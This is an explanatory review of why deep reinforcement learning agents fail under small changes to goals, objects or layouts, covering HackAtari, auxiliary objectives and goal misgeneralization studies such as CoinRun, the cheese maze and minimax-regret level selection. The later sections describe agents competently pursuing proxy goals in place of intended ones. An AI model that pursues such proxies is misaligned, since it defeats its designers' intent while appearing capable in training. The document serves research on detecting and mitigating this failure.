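# Why deep reinforcement learning agents fail when goals, objects or layouts change slightly, and whether auxiliary objectives help

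## What counts as a small change, and what is an auxiliary objective?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network with many layers. Such programs have reached superhuman scores on Atari video games and can find objects in simulated houses. But a program that has mastered a task can lose much of its performance when the goal moves, an object looks different or the walls are moved, even if the task is no harder. One proposed remedy is to train the network on an extra task, called an auxiliary objective, in addition to learning from reward. For example, the network might learn to predict what it will observe next. Researchers hope this will help it represent its surroundings more fully.

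### The agent and its network

The learner is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, often an image, and chooses an action. The environment returns a reward, a number whose rule the designer of the task has written. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training aims at the highest return, which is the discounted sum of all rewards from the present step onwards:

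G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route gives a slightly higher return. A value function estimates the return from a given state. An action-value function estimates the return from a given state and first action.

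Algorithms differ in which of these they learn. DQN (deep Q-network) learns action values and picks the action with the highest value. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Model-based agents, such as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, learn a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to actions, and plan with it or practise inside it.

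In most of these networks, the early layers, called the encoder, turn an observation into a list of numbers called features, which make up the representation. Later layers, called heads, compute action values or action probabilities using only these features. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that learning slows down if the encoder keeps too much information, and that the best policy is ruled out if it keeps too little.

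An agent in a 5×5 grid can earn the full return in training without learning to use the goal's position. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, sees a picture of the grid with itself and the goal marked, and moves one cell at a time. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task. In training the goal is always in the top right corner, so the rule "go up, then right" earns the full return and takes the shortest route, eight moves. The rule doesn't depend on where the goal is. The agent only needs to see from the picture whether it has reached the top row. If we then move the goal to the centre of the grid, an agent following this rule still walks up the left edge and along the top to the empty corner.

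### Contexts and the generalization gap

The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of related tasks with a contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context c. The context fixes the goal, the objects, their appearance and the layout. It can change between episodes but not within one. In Procgen, a benchmark of automatically generated arcade games, the context is the seed number from which the software builds a level. Agents train on 200 levels and are tested on the full range of levels. In the toy grid, the context is the cell that holds the goal.

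With one set of contexts for training and another for testing, the generalization gap of a policy π is its average return on the first minus its average return on the second:

Gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the training return in the grid is 1. Suppose the test places the goal with equal probability in any of the 23 cells other than the start and the old corner. The route along the edges crosses 7 of them, so the test return is 7/23, or about 0.30, and the gap is about 0.70. The agent earns the 0.30 only because some goals happen to lie on its usual route, so this return doesn't measure whether it can find a goal.

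Kirk and colleagues point out other weaknesses of the gap. An agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero, because it is equally bad everywhere. Rewards may also be on different scales in the training and test sets. They therefore recommend the gap only as a supplement to the test return.

Contexts can differ in three ways that matter here. A change of goal alters what earns the reward or where it is earned. A change of object alters what an object is or how it looks, but not its position. A change of layout moves walls or objects. Many benchmarks vary several of these at once, so nobody can tell which change caused a failure.

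Goal changes are the hardest to isolate. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the state (where things start out), 29 the observation and 20 the reward, but none varied the reward alone. If two contexts look identical and differ only in where the reward lies, no single policy can head straight for it in both, so a fair test without retraining has to show the agent the goal or tell it what the goal is.

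*Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) divides the context differently, into behavioural and physical parts. The behavioural context covers the rules, such as what each action does and what brings reward, while the physical context covers layout, geometry and location. When only the physical context changes, everything the agent has learned about the rules remains true, and it should be able to reuse that knowledge directly. A shifted wall is a change of this kind, so failure after one is hard to justify. A partial change of rules requires adaptation, and unfamiliar rules require new learning.

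### When a change is small

Pixel counts are a poor guide to how much a task has changed. Two better standards are in use.

One way to judge whether a change is small is by human performance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on Atari games. They call a variation a simplification if people keep or improve their scores on it. One variation moves the protective shields in Space Invaders to the right by 1 or 3 pixels, which players often do not notice. To check the label, they recruited 128 people and tested 15 games with one variation each. Each participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. The test covered only a small part of the collection, so for the other variations the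 label rests on the designers' judgement.

Under the other standard, which is geometric, a change is small if the best route stays the same. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find an object in simulated houses and then altered only how the houses looked. They checked in the simulator that each altered house had the same reachable floor positions, usable starting poses and number of goal objects as the original. New materials on walls, floors and ceilings cut the average success of eight types of agent from 0.94 to 0.66, even though the navigation problem was the same.

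The geometric standard is stricter and excludes some changes that should count as small. For example, moving the goal to the centre of the toy grid changes the best route, but any person would adapt at once. It seems reasonable to call a change small if it meets either standard.

Older work often relied on a looser idea of similarity. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used the alternative modes that came with the original Atari games, reasoning that they look alike and call for similar strategies. Some of these modes are clearly harder, with faster cars or later levels, so a lower score could reflect difficulty alone. To check for this, they also trained a new DQN agent from scratch in each mode. In a Space Invaders mode with shields that slide from side to side, the agent trained on the default game averaged 259 points and the new agent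 averaged 754, so the mode was learnable and the shortfall came from the transfer. The HackAtari experiments later found that the scores of newer algorithms also dropped, on changes chosen to be no harder for people.

### Three ways to test a trained agent

In a zero-shot test, the agent acts in the changed context with no further training. In frozen-representation transfer, researchers freeze the trained encoder and train only a new value function or policy on top. In fine-tuning, training continues from the old weights and may change the encoder too.

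Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, used the frozen kind in a small maze. They trained a DQN agent to reach one goal, copied its encoder into a new agent, froze the encoder, and trained the new agent to reach a different goal. They counted the representation as transferred if the new agent learned faster than one that started from scratch. The agents' input image showed the agent's position but not the goal, so a zero-shot test would have made no sense.

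The toy grid shows why the protocols can give different results for agents that looked the same in training. The "go up, then right" agent fails the zero-shot test when the goal moves to the centre. In frozen transfer to that new, fixed goal, a new head can easily learn the task if the encoder passes on the agent's full position. If the encoder passes on only whether the agent is in the top row, the head cannot tell the lower cells apart and so cannot steer to the centre reliably. Fine-tuning can succeed with either encoder, given enough practice.

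Published results show the same split, so a good score under one protocol is weak evidence about performance under the others. Farebrother and colleagues found that DQN agents did badly zero-shot, but that fine-tuning features learned with regularization (techniques that discourage a network from memorizing) made learning in a new mode considerably faster. Wang and colleagues later found that the frozen representation of Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, helped in other modes of three Atari games. *TD-JEPA* (2025), which studies representations trained to predict future ones, reports that frozen representations could beat full fine-tuning in one maze task but held agents back in DMC, a set of simulated control tasks.

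"Zero-shot" has a second meaning in work on behavioural foundation models, such as *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026). There, zero-shot reinforcement learning means that an agent explores without any reward, then receives a sample of states labelled with a new reward and must immediately produce a good policy for it. The labelled sample describes the new task to the agent, whereas an agent in a zero-shot test as defined above gets only its ordinary observations.

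### Incompetence and competent error

A low test return can come from two different failures. The agent may no longer move competently, bumping into walls or getting stuck, or it may move as skilfully as before but go to the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the first a failure of capability generalization and the second goal misgeneralization. In an experiment similar to the toy grid, they trained an agent on generated mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner. When they placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and navigated through unfamiliar mazes to the corner.

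The corner is a proxy goal, one that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. An agent stuck against a wall and an agent waiting in the wrong corner both score zero, so return alone cannot distinguish them, and someone has to look at where the agent went. Langosco and colleagues consider competent pursuit of the wrong goal more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable one mostly causes accidents.

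### Adding a second loss

A network learns by lowering a number called the loss. An auxiliary objective adds a term to it:

total loss = RL loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The weight λ sets how much the extra term counts. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early and influential example, the UNREAL agent, which was trained with several such terms at once. One term trained the network to predict the next reward from recent frames. Learning to make these predictions shaped the network's features, but the agent never used the predictions to choose actions. UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score on a set of three-dimensional maze tasks, against 54% for the same agent without the extra terms, but these were the kinds of task it had trained on. When Wang and colleagues later tested transfer to new goals, many auxiliary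 objectives in networks with standard activations gave no advantage over learning from scratch.

The extra term works through the encoder. The policy or value function has its own head, and the auxiliary objective usually has another. After each batch of experience, the training procedure computes a gradient for each loss, the direction in which the weights would have to move to change that loss fastest. Each head follows only its own. The encoder feeds both heads, so both gradients flow back into it, and its weights θ move by the weighted sum:

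θ ← θ − α(∇RL loss + λ·∇auxiliary loss)

where α is the step size. The auxiliary objective can therefore make the encoder keep information that reward alone would have let it drop.

An auxiliary loss can also hinder the main task. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, illustrate this with a single shared weight θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20 the gradients are −60 and −40, so both push θ upwards and the auxiliary loss speeds up training. At θ = 5 they are −10 and +10. With λ = 1 they cancel, and training stops there with a main loss of 25, although 0 was possible. With λ = 0.1 it would stop near 9.1, with a main loss of about 0.8. An encoder with many weights can satisfy both losses more easily, so the conflict may be less severe. Du and colleagues proposed using the auxiliary gradient only while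 it does not oppose the main one. They proved that the main task then still converges, but not that it converges faster. Echchahed and Castro later noted that no theory guarantees a benefit to the main task, and that λ still needs tuning by hand.

In the toy grid, an objective that predicts the agent's next position would force the encoder to represent its current position. That would allow frozen transfer to a goal in the centre to succeed, but it would not help in the zero-shot test. Even reconstructing the whole image might not help there, because the goal never moves in training and the auxiliary head can learn to draw it in the same corner every time without information from the encoder. And even if the encoder did pass on the goal's position, the policy would earn no extra reward in training for using it.

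## Do agents still play well when a familiar game is altered or simplified?

Researchers usually train and score an agent on the same Atari game, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent could handle a slightly different one. Agents did poorly in early tests of this. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and found that it played poorly once they moved the paddle up a little. Witty and colleagues (2018) studied Amidar, in which the player paints a grid of lines while avoiding enemies, and found that starting the game with just one segment already filled in disrupted a trained agent's play. In the same year, Farebrother and colleagues found the weak transfer between Atari game modes described above.

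These studies tested older algorithms on few games, and some of the changes made the games harder. Blüml and colleagues' HackAtari study (May 2025) was broader and focused on changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Its results mostly agree with the earlier ones.

### Why an easier game is a sharper test

A drop in score is difficult to interpret if the change makes the game harder, as with the harder Atari modes or faster cars in a road-crossing game. But if the cars stop and the score still falls, difficulty can't be the reason, because an agent that had learned to cross when the road is clear should do at least as well as before.

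Three of the variations show the range:

- In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. In the variation, all the cars stand still.
- In Pong, the opponent normally follows the ball up and down. In the "lazy enemy" variation, it stays still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it back.
- In Space Invaders, the small shift of the shields mentioned earlier mainly tests whether an agent depends on exact positions.

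The games' source code isn't openly available, so HackAtari changes the console's memory while a game is running. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the collection, explains how this works. In Freeway, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and writing a zero into each turns every car black. In Pong, two cells, 21 and 50, hold the position of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect. To make the opponent lazy, the software checks which way the ball is moving by comparing its position with its position one step earlier. If the ball is moving towards the agent, the software keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to where the paddle was when it hit the ball.

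### What happened to the scores

Blüml and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at the console's 60 frames per second, then tested them without further training on one to four variations of each of 17 games. The appendix lists 32 variations, although the paper also gives the total as 30. The agents that learned from pixels used DQN, three of its descendants, PPO or IMPALA, in which many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel for one central learner.

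In the human comparison, people improved on 13 of the 15 games, while even IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10. The researchers recruited 160 people and analysed the scores of the 128 mentioned earlier. The paper also gives a figure of 134 once, which doesn't match its own account.

"Performance" here is measured against random play:

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

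PC is the performance change, S is the agent's score and R is a random player's score, with S and R measured in both the modified and the original game. A PC of 0 means that performance did not change, and −1 means that the agent does no better than random play in the modified game. For example, in the 2024 experiments a PPO agent scored 16.0 in ordinary Pong and −12.6 against the lazy enemy, where random play scored −20.1. Assuming random play scores the same in the original game, the agent went from 36.1 points above random to 7.5, a PC of −0.79.

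An agent can suffer a loss of this kind and still score highly. IMPALA's average on the altered games was still above the human reference score. For example, an agent that falls from five times the human reference score to twice that score has lost 60% of its performance but is still ahead. The paper's title, which claims that these agents are "not even close" to human intelligence, therefore describes how they respond to change much better than how well they play. On a poster about the study, Blüml and colleagues give the average losses for ten kinds of agent, including four that receive objects instead of raw pixels. The losses range from 0.2 to 1.4, where 1 is the gap between random play and the human reference.

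### The Pong shortcut

The cause of failure is easiest to trace in Pong. Each player moves a paddle up and down, and a good player moves it to the height where the ball will arrive. The opponent is a simple program that keeps its paddle close to the ball's height, so during training the height of the opponent's paddle predicts the ball's height well.

That lets an agent follow either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Both rules put its own paddle in nearly the same place and earn nearly the same reward, so training does little to favour one over the other. The lazy enemy's paddle stays where it was while the ball travels towards the agent, so an agent that follows that paddle goes to the wrong height and misses.

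The drop from 16.0 to −12.6 fits this explanation. Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the lazy-enemy version from the start, and those agents scored 18.1, so the altered game can be learned. Earlier work found that agents also stopped catching the ball when the opponent was invisible.

A saliency map (also called an importance map) highlights the parts of an image that most affect the network's choice of action, but it doesn't show how the network uses them. In Pong, the map highlights the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that understands the game, since a sensible player might watch the opponent in order to aim the ball past it. But an agent that copies the height of the opponent's paddle can produce the same highlights as one that aims away from it. To tell the two apart, someone has to alter the game to break the link between the opponent's paddle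 and the ball, then see what the agent does.

### Drops that have another cause

The 2024 paper is smaller than the 2025 study. Its agents trained for only 10 million frames, and its human averages come from as few as three people per game. But it usefully reports how well PPO does when it trains on the altered game itself.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | PPO, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
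|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway, cars aligned | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Frostbite, ice stays still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
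| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The Kangaroo and Donkey Kong rows look like the most dramatic failures, but I-can-only-play-the-original is not the best reading of them. 

PPO scored zero in the version without barrels, even when it trained on that version. A player there has to reach the end of the level to score, and the agents had never earned a reward for doing that. People walked to the end. This is a failure to explore, so it gives little evidence about whether agents rely on shortcuts. Boxing with one arm is not a simplification, since people did worse too.

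Pong and Ms. Pac-Man are much better evidence. In both, PPO mastered the altered game when trained on it and did badly otherwise. The human gains are less certain in some cases. In Pong, the rise from −13.7 to −12.2 is well within the spread between players, and people scored about the same as the PPO agent did after its collapse.

### Does it help to give the agent objects?

Giving agents a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels doesn't seem to solve the problem. Blüml and colleagues tested several such object-centric agents. The agents withstood changes of colour, which is unsurprising if colour isn't part of their input, but they mostly failed to cope with changes to the gameplay.

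Part of the trouble may lie in how the list gives positions. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared the usual screen coordinates with coordinates measured from the player's own character. Suppose a reward sits five pixels to the right of the player. In screen coordinates, this situation gives different numbers everywhere on the screen, and the agent has to learn the same response again and again. Subtracting the player's position p from an object's position q removes the difference, because a shift b of the whole scene cancels out:

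(q + b) − (p + b) = q − p

A transformer and a simpler fully connected network were trained on the original games and tested on ten HackAtari variations. When positions were given as screen coordinates, the transformer lost 30% of its performance and the simpler network lost 62%. When positions were given relative to the player, the losses were 4% and 7%. In a version of Freeway with stopped cars, the two networks using screen coordinates fell from 31 points to 8 and 0, while both networks using relative coordinates stayed at 32.

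The researchers read the objects' positions from the game's memory, so the agents never had to handle detection errors. The method also requires someone to choose the reference object. In a separate game of tag, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with positions measured from the player and 1.4 with positions measured from a fixed landmark. Relative coordinates did little to help the transformer in a different Ms. Pac-Man maze, where its score fell from 2,449 to 214.

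In the same experiments, an ordinary PPO agent that learned from pixels lost only 7% of its performance on the ten variations, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 study. It lost nothing in Freeway with stopped cars, although Blüml and colleagues had presented crossing a road without moving traffic as a typical failure. In Pong, it scored 17 points both in the original and in a variation that hides the opponent. But the 7% is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and so obscures some large losses. The agent's score fell by 84% in Frostbite with rearranged ice and by 88% in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, though it barely changed in most of the other games. When Derstroff and colleagues instead shifted the whole picture within its empty border, the pixel agent lost 88% of its performance. Agents can apparently be robust to one small change and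 fail badly under another, so an average over variations depends heavily on which ones are included.

A second follow-up, *JAXtari* by Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), supports the broader pattern. They rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in new code that anyone can edit, trained PPO on 15 of the originals, and tested it on altered versions. Performance fell on most of the variations, including simplifications and variations that swapped images without changing the gameplay. Side effects of memory editing can't explain these drops, because the researchers changed the games' code instead of overwriting their memory.

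### Is the comparison fair?

People start with a great deal of knowledge that the agents lack, including that a parked car won't run anyone over. They also kept learning during the test, whereas the agents' networks no longer changed. The people all played the altered game last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. These differences weaken the comparison between people and agents, but they don't explain why the agents' scores fell, because each agent's score is compared with its own score in the original game.

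A stronger objection is that an easier game can still look unfamiliar. The agents see four successive frames at a time, which lets them detect motion. In Freeway the cars always move during training, so four frames with motionless cars are a new kind of input, and the network's response to them may be arbitrary. A low score then shows that the agent didn't generalize, but not that it had learned a particular shortcut. Even turning all the cars black, which doesn't change the traffic, lowered PPO's Freeway score by about a fifth. The objection applies less to Pong, because each frame with a lazy enemy looks like ordinary Pong and the main novelty is the relation between the paddle and the ball.

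The kind of change a benchmark contains therefore matters. In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications alter the objective or the best strategy, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret. They recommend reporting changes of appearance, dynamics and reward separately, and keeping simplifications apart from harder variants.

Finally, the agents trained on a single version of each game, so they could not have learned that the opponent's paddle was an unreliable cue or that the shields might move. This limits the conclusion to agents trained in this way. Two ways to broaden their experience are to pre-train them on several games and to vary the game itself during training. JAXtari makes the second practical because it lets a PPO agent play 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on one graphics processor.

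## What do agents pursue when the goal moves or changes?

Varying a game during training helps only with the features that vary. Procgen generates new walls, platforms and enemies for every level, and agents that train on many levels can learn to get through levels they have never seen. But if the goal is always in the same place, as in the toy grid, learning to reach that place is enough to succeed in training. Langosco and colleagues built several tests on this idea, and most later work on the problem starts from them.

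### The coin, the cheese and the keys

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them without further training on levels with the coin in a random accessible spot. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to explain how an AI system can draw the wrong lesson from its training.

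An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To allow for this, the researchers worked out how often an agent would have collected an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the real coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin had at least some effect on their behavior.

Agents missed the coin far less often in the test when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and more random placement helped further.

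The failure was harder to remove in the maze with the cheese in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. Agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still works well when the cheese is always near it. Training on a few levels with the goal far away may therefore help more than training on many levels with the goal slightly displaced, although the two experiments used different games.

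In the third game, the proxy, collecting keys, is a means to the goal, opening chests. The agent moves through a maze, uses one key to open each chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agents still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying.

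Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents pursue such proxies instead of the intended goal because the proxies are easier to learn. Moving right is simpler than recognizing a coin, and an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests.

### Two parts of one agent can learn different proxies

PPO jointly trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the return from the current state. Because the critic's estimates guide the actor's training, one might expect both to have learned the same wrong goal in CoinRun.

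To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agents kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times they reached it, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An agent that sought the states where its critic's estimates were highest would have stopped there.

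The actor had learned something like "move right", and the critic something like "be at the wall". Anyone using the critic's estimates to predict what the agent would do would therefore have been wrong. The result also means that an actor might learn the wrong goal even if its critic learned the right one.

### What counts as pursuing a goal

Goal misgeneralization is defined only by behaviour. The agent acts as if it were maximizing a different reward function, but its network need not contain a plan or a description of its goal.

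Langosco and colleagues make "acts as if" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. One explanation is that the path comes from an agent seeking some reward function R. The other is that it comes from a "device", a fixed rule d that need not aim at anything. Each explanation averages over the possible reward functions or rules, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R)·η(R)

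p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d)·η(d)

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its paths.

The test used a small grid with four kinds of path. When a path led skilfully to the goal's old position, its negative log probability (lower means more probable) was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. Another policy had memorized one route and acted at random when it started elsewhere. Its figures were 72 and 69, and the probability of an agent fell to about 0.07. The "go up, then right" agent in the toy grid could be of either kind, since it has only ever started in one corner. Moving its starting point would help show which kind it is.

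The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so researchers usually watch where the agent goes. Sometimes they can also read its policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis, describes policies written as decision trees, which a person can follow branch by branch. One such policy solved a small grid world with the goal always in the top right corner and lava always in the same cells. The tree was small enough to read, and it showed that the policy had not learned to look for the goal. Retraining on randomized layouts fixed this. A person can't read a network that plays CoinRun from pixels in the same way.

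Goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, or the agent will simply fail in a new context, and there must be a proxy goal for the agent to learn. Both conditions are common, so whether an agent misgeneralizes depends largely on which of the available goals its network tends to learn.

### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also tested an agent that could not rely on location. They trained it to find a yellow diagonal line at random positions in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The training reward is consistent with both choices, so choosing the gem is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to find lines.

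*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) finds a more arbitrary cause for this apparent preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours, reduced the maze to 5×5 cells and removed its dead ends. Training then took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours on a graphics processor, which let them train more than 1,000 agents.

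Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most of the new agents again preferred the gem. When the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels.

The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and training rewards all three equally. An agent that relies only on the green grid will not see a pure red line on a black background, but it will see a yellow gem. To check this, the researchers gave 100 agents a choice between a red line and a green line. An agent's choice in this test predicted a good part of its preference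 between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Much of the apparent preference for colour therefore came from which grid each agent happened to learn to use, though 44% of the variation remained unexplained.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, tested each on 11 pairs of objects, and found some outliers. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random play when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. A study of five agents would have about a 1% chance of including an outlier that occurs once in 512.

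### Can training history predict the goal?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents behave less arbitrarily in new situations than the effects of seeds and colour channels might suggest. They trained PPO agents in random 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. They tested 108 agents trained in this way, and later 190 more that had also seen distractor objects, on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. For each pair, they counted how often the agent reached each object first in 100 mazes.

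The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were largely consistent, although nothing in the training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, based on results from three quarters of the object pairs. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties. Still, the agents typically left most objects alone.

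Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the original yellow-gem result. This may be because Brown and Young's agents could probably see shapes more clearly. Their images had four times as many pixels and showed a smaller maze than many of those in the original experiment. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest effect of any colour. Neither study is enough to conclude that deep networks in general prefer shape or colour.

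Agents trained on one goal object and then another also tended to keep pursuing objects that shared a feature with the first. If both goals were red, the agent learned much less about the second goal's shape than it would have by training on that goal alone.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model. Each object has a value v, which is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the chance of reaching it when it is the only object is

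P(reach) = e^v / (1 + e^v)

In the model, training raises the goal's value to a ceiling, fitted at 1.43, and a table of similarities between features determines how much of the increase spreads to other objects. Assuming for simplicity that all values start at zero, the fitted model gives values of 1.43 for a red cross, 0.90 for a blue cross and 0.35 for a red ring after training on the red cross. It therefore predicts that the agent will prefer the blue cross to the red ring.

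The same arithmetic explains why learning a first goal can interfere with learning a second. Training on a red diamond already gives the red cross a value of 0.60. Later training on the red cross needs to add only 0.83 instead of 1.43, and part of that increase again goes to the color red, so the cross shape gains less value than it would have without the earlier training.

With 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the model predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs, or 79% when the researchers excluded how often an agent reached neither. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77% and 72% of pairs, respectively. Another version, which left out the order of the stages, did almost as well as the full model, so order added little to the predictions. These results come from one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze. Each agent had only one random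 seed, which is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, although the many combinations of goals partly make up for it.

### Why a nearly perfect score allows the wrong goal

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels worked well in CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) addresses how many such levels an agent needs by sorting levels according to whether they can reveal that an agent is pursuing a given proxy goal.

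A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. For example, if the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than a set amount C. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. Only distinguishing levels give an agent an incentive to stop pursuing the proxy.

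Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that always follows the proxy might score 1 on the other 99% and 0 on the rest:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

This is within 0.01 of a perfect score, and real training rarely gets an agent exactly to the optimum. But if every level is distinguishing after training, the same policy scores 0.

The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes the example. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share afterwards, and ε how far below the best average return training may stop. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere. After training, this policy falls short of the best return by more than β × C. The proof constructs such a policy, which loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others,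 so its average loss in training is at most α.

More optimization doesn't help if α is zero. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma for that case. If the true goal and another goal have the same best policies in every training situation, a training method that finds a perfectly capable agent may still find one that pursues the other goal. The toy grid is such a case as long as its goal never leaves the corner.

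Both results show only what training could produce. They leave out the network's inductive biases, which could favour the true goal. Such a bias may explain how 2% could be enough in CoinRun. Because the results omit these biases, only experiments can show what share a particular agent needs.

### Choosing levels by regret

If distinguishing levels are rare, one remedy is to find them and train on them more often. The difficulty is that nobody may know in advance which proxy the agent will pick up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using regret, the shortfall from the best possible return on a level θ:

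regret(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An agent that walks to the corner has zero regret if the cheese is there and high regret if the cheese is elsewhere but within reach. So an adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret will pick distinguishing levels, even if no one has specified the proxy.

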